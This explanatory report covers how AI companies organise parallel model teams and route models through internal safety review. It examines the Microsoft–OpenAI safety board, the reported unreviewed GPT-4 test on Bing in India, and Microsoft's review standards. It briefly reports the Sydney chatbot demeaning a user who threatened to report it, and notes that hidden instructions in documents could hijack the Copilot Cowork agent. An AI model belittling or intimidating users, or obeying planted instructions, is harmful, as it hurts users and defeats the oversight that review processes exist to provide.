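# How companies organise frontier model teams and route their models through internal review

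## Why companies run several model teams, and where review fits in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few companies can afford to train one. Several of these companies have parallel teams, which are two or more groups, within one company or across a partnership, building models that could serve the same purpose.

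Most of these companies also promise to check a model for serious dangers before releasing it to the public. By December 2025 twelve developers had published policies on how they would do this, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Whether a company keeps this promise depends a good deal on how it organises its teams, because reviewers can only judge the models sent to them, and every extra team adds another way for a model to reach users.

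### The life of a model

Engineers typically start by collecting and cleaning a model's training data. They then pretrain the model, which learns from an immense body of text to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes a great deal of computing power, and the resulting model follows instructions badly. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for finished tasks, until it works as an assistant or as an agent that carries out long jobs by itself. Staff then start using it, perhaps to write the company's own code. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model. If the company releases the model to customers, it may later update it by retraining it, changing its standing instructions or giving it access to new tools.

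In practice, the stages often overlap and repeat, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages. One team may post-train another team's pretrained model for its own product. The company then has two models and must decide whether the review of one covers the other.

A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body approves. It can come before any of these steps. Refusing approval before pretraining wastes little money, but nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do, so reviewers must rely on plans, such as how much computing power the team intends to use. After post-training they can test the finished model, but by then the company has spent the money and probably has a launch date. A gate before internal use is useful because the model may get privileged access to company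 systems before any outsider has seen it. Changes made months after launch need their own gate.

A review trigger is a fact about a model or its use that makes review compulsory, such as the model's training compute or its score on a test of dangerous capability. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Models are usually tested during training, before deployment and after it.

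Internal use of frontier models has received the least scrutiny. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies might govern internal deployment, acknowledges a "significant information gap" about how it is currently organised. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system to outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that external assurance largely did not cover the risks of using frontier models in-house before release.

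### Who builds

Companies organise their model teams in roughly four ways. Some have one merged lab, where a single leader decides which models get computing power. Google moved to this arrangement after years with two labs. Others keep rival labs, each with its own leader and line of models. A third arrangement pairs a research lab that explores methods with a product group that turns some of them into products. Finally, a company may run an in-house team while also selling a partner's models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's.

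Each arrangement can weaken review in a different way. A merged lab has fewer routes to watch, but its leader may control both the launch date and the people who could delay it. Rival labs have a reason to keep results from each other, including bad results from safety tests. When a research lab hands a model to a product group, the lab may assume that the product group will test it, while the product group assumes that the lab already has. When a company uses a partner's model, the people who know how it was trained work for another company. These are coordination failures, in which teams duplicate work, withhold information or leave a duty undone because each answers only for its own part.

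### Why pay for the same thing twice

The economist Richard Nelson made the economic argument for parallel teams in a 1961 paper on research and development, using the example of a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through his numbers. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and has a 0.4 chance of being a good design. Test flights then show whether it is. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes a good design if it has one, and otherwise finishes a poor one.

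With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. A second prototype adds $10 million at the start but raises the chance of having at least one good design to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the expected total falls to $88 million and the aircraft arrives about seven months sooner. The table extends the calculation on the same assumptions, and its last column adds Nelson's charge of $1 million for each month of waiting.

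| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". The bottom row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, and left out the option of starting with one and building another only if the first disappoints. That option is the cheapest of all, but also the slowest. The case for parallel work therefore depends heavily on the cost of delay, which an AI company will put very high if it believes a few months' lead is worth billions.

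In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) argued that parallel paths are most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach will work, and prototypes are cheap relative to the whole system. Frontier AI easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. Although small experiments are cheap, a full pretraining run is a large part of the total cost, so Nelson's argument supports parallel research much better than it supports building two full-size models.

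The second team also takes computing power and scarce experienced researchers that the first team wanted. Both teams may clean similar data, build similar tools and repeat the same failed experiment. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models this duplication between firms and finds that competition can produce too much of it, even though some is worthwhile under uncertainty. A single company ought to waste less, since one chief executive can see both budgets and stop one of the projects, but the chief executive may not do so.

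### What more releases do to review

An example with invented numbers shows both the gain and the risk. Suppose two independent teams each have a 0.4 chance of producing a model good enough to launch. As with the aircraft, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Suppose also that the two teams make six releases between them in a year, counting updates, and that each release has a 5% chance of being wrongly routed past review. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With three releases, it would be about 14%. Six releases is plausible, since Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, and two teams each keeping that pace would make more than six in a year.

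Both results assume independence, and teams in one company are rarely independent. They hire from the same pool, read the same internal papers and may start from the same pretrained model. If one fails because a shared idea was wrong, the other probably fails too. With a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the chance of at least one success drops from 0.64 to 0.52. With perfect correlation it is 0.4, the same as with one team. Scherer points out that learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for running them, but while sharing makes each team better, it also makes the teams more alike.

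Suppose the review errors are correlated because every miss has one cause, such as a badly worded rule that all the staff misread in the same way. The chance of at least one miss in a year then falls from 26% to 5%, but when the error occurs, all six releases skip review together. The chance of all six skipping review is now one in twenty, compared with about one in 64 million if the errors were independent. The average number of missed reviews is 0.3 a year in both cases. A company with one shared process should therefore expect fewer years with missed reviews but many more misses in those years, so it has good reason to have someone outside the process check the routing.

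### Who reviews, and how review fails

Central review is done by a body that answers to the whole company rather than to the team that built the model. This body can compare teams and hold them to one standard, but it tends to see a model late and depends on the builders for information. In embedded review, safety or responsible-AI staff work inside the team building the model. They hear about problems early, in meetings where engineers discuss them, but they usually share a manager and a deadline with the people they are checking. In many companies, embedded staff do the daily work and a central body decides the hard cases.

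Under any of these arrangements, a reviewer may have only the power to advise. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an essay on control of frontier AI, asks who inside an organisation can actually stop a system, rather than recommend stopping it, request a delay or publish concerns. Its standard is the rocket launch, where a controller polls every station and one "no-go" holds the rocket, without whoever calls it having to persuade anyone else.

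When an unsafe model gets out, people tend to say that review failed. That can describe three quite different events.

- Review bypass: a model or change goes into use without the review that the company's own rules require. Example: a team labels a new model a minor update and launches it without the compulsory safety review.
- Coverage gap: a model or change goes unreviewed because no rule requires its review. Example: the rules cover public releases only, and thousands of employees work with an unreleased model that nobody has assessed.
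- Overruling: review takes place, objects, and someone with the authority to do so sets the objection aside. Example: the review board advises against a launch and the chief executive goes ahead.

The remedies also differ. A company can guard against bypass by making it impossible for engineers to switch on a model without a recorded approval. This does not fix a coverage gap, where everyone has followed the rules and the rules need rewriting. Overruling depends on who holds power, and a company's policy may allow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that at OpenAI, for instance, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things internal auditors could check.

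### Why reviewers came to depend on goodwill

Researchers began interviewing the people who do this work some years before most companies had frontier safety policies, and three of those early field studies are useful as history. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on ethnographic fieldwork and interviews with 17 people, all from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or large offices in California. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly held in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews and about 40 hours spent observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The samples are small and include only people willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined,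 some because of non-disclosure agreements. The staff in these studies mostly dealt with fairness and social harm in ordinary machine-learning products, which is quite different from testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

All three describe similar working conditions. Reviewers often had no settled place in the company. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about where in the hierarchy responsibility for ethics belonged and which executive should oversee it. Of the 26 practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 did the work in their own time, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Several companies formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to users.

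Product managers controlled budgets and schedules, and product teams often had to use their own money and time if a reviewer wanted a dataset relabelled or a fairness test run. Teams commonly asked reviewers for advice after training a model and shortly before launch, when a serious objection meant rushed work or a delay. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if doing so would hinder a launch.

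The reviewers therefore relied on persuasion. One worked out which member of a product team had the most influence and made sure that person was in the room. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. This could work well with a sympathetic team, but it depended on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations kept disrupting; one intern had three bosses in three months. Busy teams could also easily opt out. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if a check looks like a roadblock without value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

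In the clearest case, a director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He said that a small team could not audit every product and that each team had its own standards. His account suggests a gap in the fairness team's coverage, though he did not see one, and nothing in it suggests that he broke a rule. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups proposed the opposite arrangement, in which people at many levels of the company could veto an AI system and no other consideration could overrule the veto.

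Conditions have improved since, though less than the new specialised roles might suggest. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025; five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Studies from 2023 onwards show more specialised roles, more routine testing and more written policy. Yet more than 120 of the papers report that companies put responsible-AI work behind other AI development, and practitioners still often have to fit their checks into timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Formal review boards remain fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority. Deng and colleagues warn that without explicit ownership and staff, the work risks becoming "dependent on individual goodwill".

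This evidence comes mostly from interviews, which 106 of the papers used, so it reflects what staff say happens more than what researchers observed. It also comes largely from companies working on older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues say future research should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may produce different habits. For now, outsiders know about review inside those labs mainly from company documents, sworn testimony and allegations in the press.

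## The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board and the GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI began working together in 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built those models into products such as its search engine, Bing, so a model could reach the public through either company. The two companies set up a joint review body, the Deployment Safety Board, to check the most capable models before release. In late 2022, according to former OpenAI employees, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

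The safety board reviewed models. OpenAI's directors sat on a different board, which oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors' complaint was largely that Altman had not told them what the safety board had or had not approved.

### How the safety board was supposed to work

The main public description is in Microsoft (2023), a paper on the company's AI safety policies prepared for the British government before the UK AI Safety Summit. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the joint process in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required one. A model that reached a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on had to go to the safety board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include putting an OpenAI model into a Microsoft product, so on paper the rule covered public releases by both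 companies.

Staff at the two companies prepared detailed files for each review, recording how they had looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them, sometimes with the help of outside evaluators. The safety board's job included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product on its own, and at that stage it could also test safeguards such as content filters. By October 2023 the safety board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

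Microsoft's description of the safety board omits several things that turned out to matter: thresholds, members, a voting rule, and what happens when one company objects and the other wants to go ahead. Microsoft wrote it about a year after the India test, and the rules may have been looser in 2022. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until late 2023, later testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

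In the same paper, Microsoft presented Bing's chatbot as an example of careful release. Its staff had tested the model with OpenAI, run many rounds of attacks on the chatbot before a limited preview, and then widened access in steps. Microsoft did not mention the tests in India in this example.

### What happened in India

Microsoft says it began testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. The chatbot cannot have used GPT-4 at first, because OpenAI had not yet built that model. By Microsoft's account, OpenAI shared its next model with the company in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft began exploring how to use it in Bing. At some point that year, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India.

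On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's public support forum that the chatbot Sydney had become rude after he compared it to a robot called Sofia. According to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), when Gupta warned that he might report Sydney, it replied that nobody would listen to him or believe him, and added the words quoted in the title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resembled what other users saw three months later. The replies alone are not enough to identify the model Gupta was using, and it may have been an older one.

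Few people noticed the complaint until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, drew attention to it and remarked that the Microsoft representative on the forum had no idea what was going on. By then Microsoft had launched the new Bing as a limited preview, and Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and said it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks.

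The claim that the India test had skipped review became public in June 2024, in a *New York Times* report that the NZ Herald also carried. Its source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April. Kokotajlo said some employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4. He also said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval, so that part of his account is second-hand. By his account, the board found out about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

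Accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew about the test beforehand. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway, but OpenAI's leadership was unaware of it at the time. Both claims can be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if the leaders knew of a proposal but not that Microsoft had acted on it. Kokotajlo's account, in which the safety board learned of the test from users' complaints, fits either explanation.

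OpenAI's directors heard about it by chance. According to the *New Yorker* passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored". It is unclear from these accounts when Altman himself found out, which matters a great deal in judging his silence.

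### Microsoft's changing account

Microsoft gave its first explanation in February 2023, after Schmidt's discovery. A spokesperson said that Sydney ran on "earlier models" and that the company had begun testing it in India in late 2020. Semafor received nearly the same statement. The statement may well have been accurate about how the tests began, but it did not identify the model Indian users had been talking to in late 2022.

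In June 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied Kokotajlo's claims, telling the *New York Times* that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft had first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. His mention of a predecessor is puzzling, since Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the companies had reorganised or renamed the board in the meantime.

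According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later reversed Shaw's denial about the model and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The outlet places the confirmation after the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026 but gives neither an exact date nor Microsoft's words, so the timing is uncertain. The confirmation, as reported, does not address whether the safety board had approved the test. The evidence on that question still comes from the former employees and the *New Yorker*.

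If they are right, this was a review bypass. The main doubt is whether the 2022 rules counted a trial on some users in one country as a release. Microsoft's 2023 wording seems to cover such a trial, because members of the public were using the model in a Microsoft product. If the earlier wording did not, this was a coverage gap instead. The employee's word "breach" suggests that at least some people at OpenAI thought Microsoft had broken a rule, and the *New Yorker* describes the missing review as required.

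### Two other disputes about approval

Some press accounts conflate the India test with two disputes about what Altman told colleagues, although the people involved and the outcomes were different.

| | India test | GPT-4 enhancements | Murati's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Late 2022 | Winter 2022 | Probably 2023 |
| What allegedly went wrong | Microsoft began a test without the safety board's approval | Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements, when it had approved one | Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, when they had not |
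| Did users get something unreviewed? | Reportedly yes | Not established | No, by her account |
| Main evidence | Former employees, press reports and sworn testimony | A journalist's book | Sworn testimony |

The account of the dispute over enhancements comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman's silence about India is a separate complaint in the excerpt.

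This was a failure of reporting, regardless of what happened to the other two enhancements. A director who relied on Altman's word would have believed that the release gate was working. Altman may have misunderstood the safety board's decisions or misrepresented them, and Hagey's account, as summarised, does not establish which. Either way, the directors could not do their job with the information he gave them.

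Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time and briefly replaced Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Her account came out in May 2026, when lawyers played her recorded testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and made sure the safety board reviewed the model.

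Nobody ultimately bypassed the review in this case, which is easy to miss in some of the coverage. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported the false statement but not the review that followed. Murati was also less hostile to Altman than the headlines suggest. She testified that he was at times deceptive and created "chaos" among executives, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

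At the trial, McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed internal safety review before launch, as Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* relates. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati was probably talking about the same model, since in both her account and McCauley's, Altman wrongly said that no review was necessary. If so, Molo's claim conflicts with Murati's sworn account, which deserves more weight because she was the executive who arranged the review.

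Molo made this claim while questioning David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, who had to assume that Molo's facts were true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reply is an opinion about what directors should do and adds no evidence that Altman released the model without review.

### Campbell, McCauley and the replies

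Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The safety board came up because his lawyers wanted to show that the company had neglected safety and that Altman could not be trusted.

Rosie Campbell, a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, had worked at the company on preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can. She testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent. She wanted processes that people followed reliably to be in place before the technology became more powerful.

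Her argument is good, because a company usually learns that a model is fairly harmless by reviewing it. If a team may skip review whenever it expects no trouble, then review depends on the judgement of the people most eager to launch. A small trial is still a sensible way to discover behaviour like that in Roose's conversation, which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said afterwards would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But the safety board could have approved a small trial and required somebody to read the complaints. Gupta's post was on Microsoft's own forum for more than two months before the new Bing launched.

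On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This damaged Musk's position more than it damaged her evidence about India, which did not depend on how xAI behaves.

Jurors also saw McCauley's recorded testimony that day, about the directors' dependence on Altman. She said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". OpenAI's structure allowed a nonprofit board to resist pressure from investors, but she thought this worked only if the leadership kept the directors informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any real communication with the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but McCauley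 made much the same complaint.

OpenAI's replies were mostly general. In 2024 its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the whistleblowers that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The statement did not address the India test. At the trial OpenAI argued that Musk was chiefly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Miller (2026) reported that several witnesses, including the company's "chief futurist", disputed that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments.

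Altman's recorded responses are also indirect. Kokotajlo said that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but changed little. After the directors dismissed Altman that November, they pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call told the *New Yorker* that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it. He returned to his job within days, and McCauley resigned.

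Microsoft was also a defendant, and its lawyers tried to distance the company from OpenAI's internal quarrels. Lopatto noted that they kept asking witnesses to confirm that neither Microsoft nor its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been present. This was a fair point about Altman's conversations with Murati and the directors, but it does not address the India test, which Microsoft ran.

### What the verdict decided

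On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his suit too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and she dismissed the case.

The verdict therefore left open whether Microsoft skipped the safety board in India and whether Altman misled Murati or the directors. The court might not have decided either question even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims concerned the charity's mission and money, and the safety board was only part of the evidence. Murati, Campbell and McCauley gave their accounts under oath, so those accounts are stronger evidence than anonymous remarks to a reporter, but no court has ruled on their accuracy.

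### Why one company could skip a shared board

By the autumn of 2022 Microsoft had the model, the search engine, the servers and the users, so it apparently needed nothing more from OpenAI to start a test. Microsoft's staff were supposed to get the safety board's approval first, but if the reports are right, no technical control enforced this. OpenAI could in principle have withheld access until the board recorded its approval, but that would have been awkward to arrange with a partner that owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

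OpenAI could object to a launch but probably could not stop it. It reportedly advised against the India test, and Microsoft went ahead. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing. This suggests that Microsoft felt free to disregard OpenAI's advice, but it is not a second case of bypassing review, because the warning concerned the public launch of February 2023, which Shaw says had been reviewed and approved.

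If a product team ignores a reviewer in its own company, the reviewer can appeal to the chief executive. Microsoft and OpenAI had no chief executive in common. If Microsoft ignored the safety board, OpenAI could complain, rely on whatever their contract allowed, or withhold its next model. Withholding the model would have been a drastic response to a small trial, especially since OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and was about to receive a $10 billion investment from it.

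Murati was in a much stronger position. She heard about the plan to skip review before the launch and could ask the company's top lawyer whether Altman's claim was true. As chief technology officer, she also had the authority to send the model to the safety board, whereas nobody at OpenAI had comparable authority over Bing.

The safety board apparently did little after it learned of the India test. Kokotajlo complained that it failed to stop the wider rollout, which is compatible with Shaw's statement that reviewers approved the 2023 release. The reviewers may have judged the new Bing acceptable and never dealt with the earlier test. If so, Microsoft's staff learned that they could skip the safety board without consequences.

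The directors were in an even worse position, because they relied on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided. A copy of each decision would have exposed the discrepancy over the GPT-4 enhancements at once, but it would not have revealed the India test, because the safety board had made no decision about it. To catch the test, the directors would have needed a list of every OpenAI model that either company had made available to users, to check against the board's approvals.

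## Microsoft: several model lines under one company standard

Microsoft now has to review more than OpenAI's models. By 2026 it was also building its own large general-purpose models and several small ones, which it offered on the same cloud platform as its partners' models. One internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, applies to all of them. Microsoft publishes a good deal about this rulebook, but outsiders have little other evidence, so they know much more about the intended review process than about what happens in practice.

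### Who supplies the models

The Superintelligence team in the Microsoft AI division builds the MAI models. Its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, works through a problem step by step before answering and entered public preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. It has roughly 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 35 billion at a time. The team trained it from scratch and did not teach it to imitate another company's frontier model, according to Microsoft's product page *MAI-Thinking-1*. Microsoft AI also makes the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2.

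Microsoft Research works on much smaller models. Some of its Phi models can run on a personal device, and Fara-7B is an agent that operates a computer for its user. Anyone can download them.

Partners supply the rest of Microsoft's models. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the Copilot assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook used models from the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The voice feature of the consumer Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

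The MAI models and OpenAI's could do many of the same jobs, so the two companies now have parallel teams. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Microsoft can move its own products, and some of its customers, onto its own models. Such swaps were already common before MAI-Thinking-1. In 2024, Microsoft saw a growing number of product teams replace the model in an existing application, and each time it had to decide how much of the earlier review still applied.

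Microsoft sets separate requirements for models, for the platforms that host them and for the applications built on top. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how MAI-Image-2 went through all three. Staff first tested the model and reviewed more than 2,000 of its images by hand. Before they put it on Foundry, the platform where customers rent models, they ran a central set of evaluations and added filters. The team behind Bing Image Creator then added safeguards suited to its own users. A product team that switches models can therefore rely on some of the earlier testing but still has to check its own application.

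### From a few questions to a release

The Responsible AI Council is at the top and meets quarterly under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the company. Each is accountable for their own group following the rules, and a division lead runs the process for them day to day. Division leads work with "champions", employees inside the product groups who help their colleagues prepare for review.

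Microsoft combines central and embedded review. The Office of Responsible AI, the central reviewer, writes policy, advises teams and oversees the riskiest uses. The embedded review has the usual weakness that a vice president accountable for following the Standard may also be keen to launch the product.

The team building a project first answers a small set of factual questions about its technology, and a tool uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Core requirements cover every model, platform or application, while additional ones apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. The team then identifies and measures the risks and adds safeguards, and the company's responsible-AI experts review the work before release.

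A project also needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for instance by deciding who gets healthcare first;
- cause serious physical or psychological injury;
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras with computer vision might in a public square.

Microsoft forbids some uses, and no review can approve them. For the others, the Sensitive Uses team can impose requirements beyond the ordinary ones. When Microsoft built a tool that drafts conclusions for radiologists' reports, for example, the team's requirements led the developers to leave it off by default and require a radiologist to approve each draft.

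The most dangerous projects also go to the AI Red Team, a central group outside the product teams that attacks models to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), this group manually tests only models and products that count as high risk. For the rest, developers generally attack their own work, and reviewers look at the results before launch.

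Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through most of this route. It qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can act by itself. Reviewers and the Red Team listed the main dangers, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could hijack the agent. The product team then ran its own evaluations and made Cowork ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. The company reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these dangers, but gives no scores.

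Neither annual report explains who decides when a product team rejects a reviewer's requirement. The vice presidents on the Council seem the obvious people to do so, although they also run the groups whose products are under review.

### What the review figures leave out

| | 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 | Nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
| Sensitive Use cases | Not given | More than 450 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
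| AI Red Team operations | 67 | More than 100 (2025) |

Nearly 2,500 cases a year is about 48 a week. The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, roughly a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were custom projects for particular customers.

The Red Team's operations have grown more slowly than the caseload. In 2024 the team carried out about one operation for every 19 generative AI cases, compared with about one for every 25 in the latest figures. This suggests that Microsoft increasingly relies on product teams to test their own work. It does not prove that products are tested less thoroughly, because the periods do not match exactly and one operation on a model may help dozens of products that use it.

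Microsoft is also inconsistent about what it counted. In one place it says it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases, and in another it says teams "submitted" nearly 2,500 cases for expert guidance. A submission could lead to quick advice or months of work, and some of the submitted projects may never have launched.

More importantly, Microsoft does not say how many launches reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for more work. It also does not give the total number of launches, so outsiders cannot calculate the share that was reviewed. Having no refusals would not necessarily be bad, because good early advice should prevent most of them, but without the figures readers cannot tell whether the process fixes problems early or approves every launch it reviews.

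### The extra rules for frontier models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025 and revised a year later, adds a separate check for the most capable models. It tracks five dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with serious cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation of people.

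The first step is a leading-indicator assessment, which is a fairly quick screen. Staff measure general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and the use of tools, on the theory that a model will become good at these before it becomes dangerous. They do this at four stages:

1. during pretraining;
2. after pretraining;
3. after post-training;
4. before deployment.

They must also repeat the screen at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier tests don't separate exceptional models from ordinary ones. This rules out some well-known tests, such as the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on it, according to the model's technical paper (Microsoft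 AI, 2026).

The screen could miss a specialised model. A model trained heavily on biology might not get much better at general reasoning, so it could look unremarkable even if it could provide a great deal of information about pathogens. Microsoft says it would like to test for the dangerous abilities directly once the methods improve.

A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out everything it can do, for example by retraining it for the dangerous task or connecting it to useful tools. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. A model rated low or medium can go ahead with suitable safeguards. One rated high or critical needs further review and enough protection to bring its rating down to medium or lower. If Microsoft cannot lower the rating that far, it promises to pause development and deployment.

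Only three of the five dangers have written thresholds. A model reaches "high" for weapons if, among other things, it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education make a known weapon. Microsoft added the other two dangers, loss of control and manipulation, to its list in February 2026 and was still researching how to test a model for them and how much risk to accept. Until it sets those limits, reviewers cannot point to a score for either danger that should stop a release.

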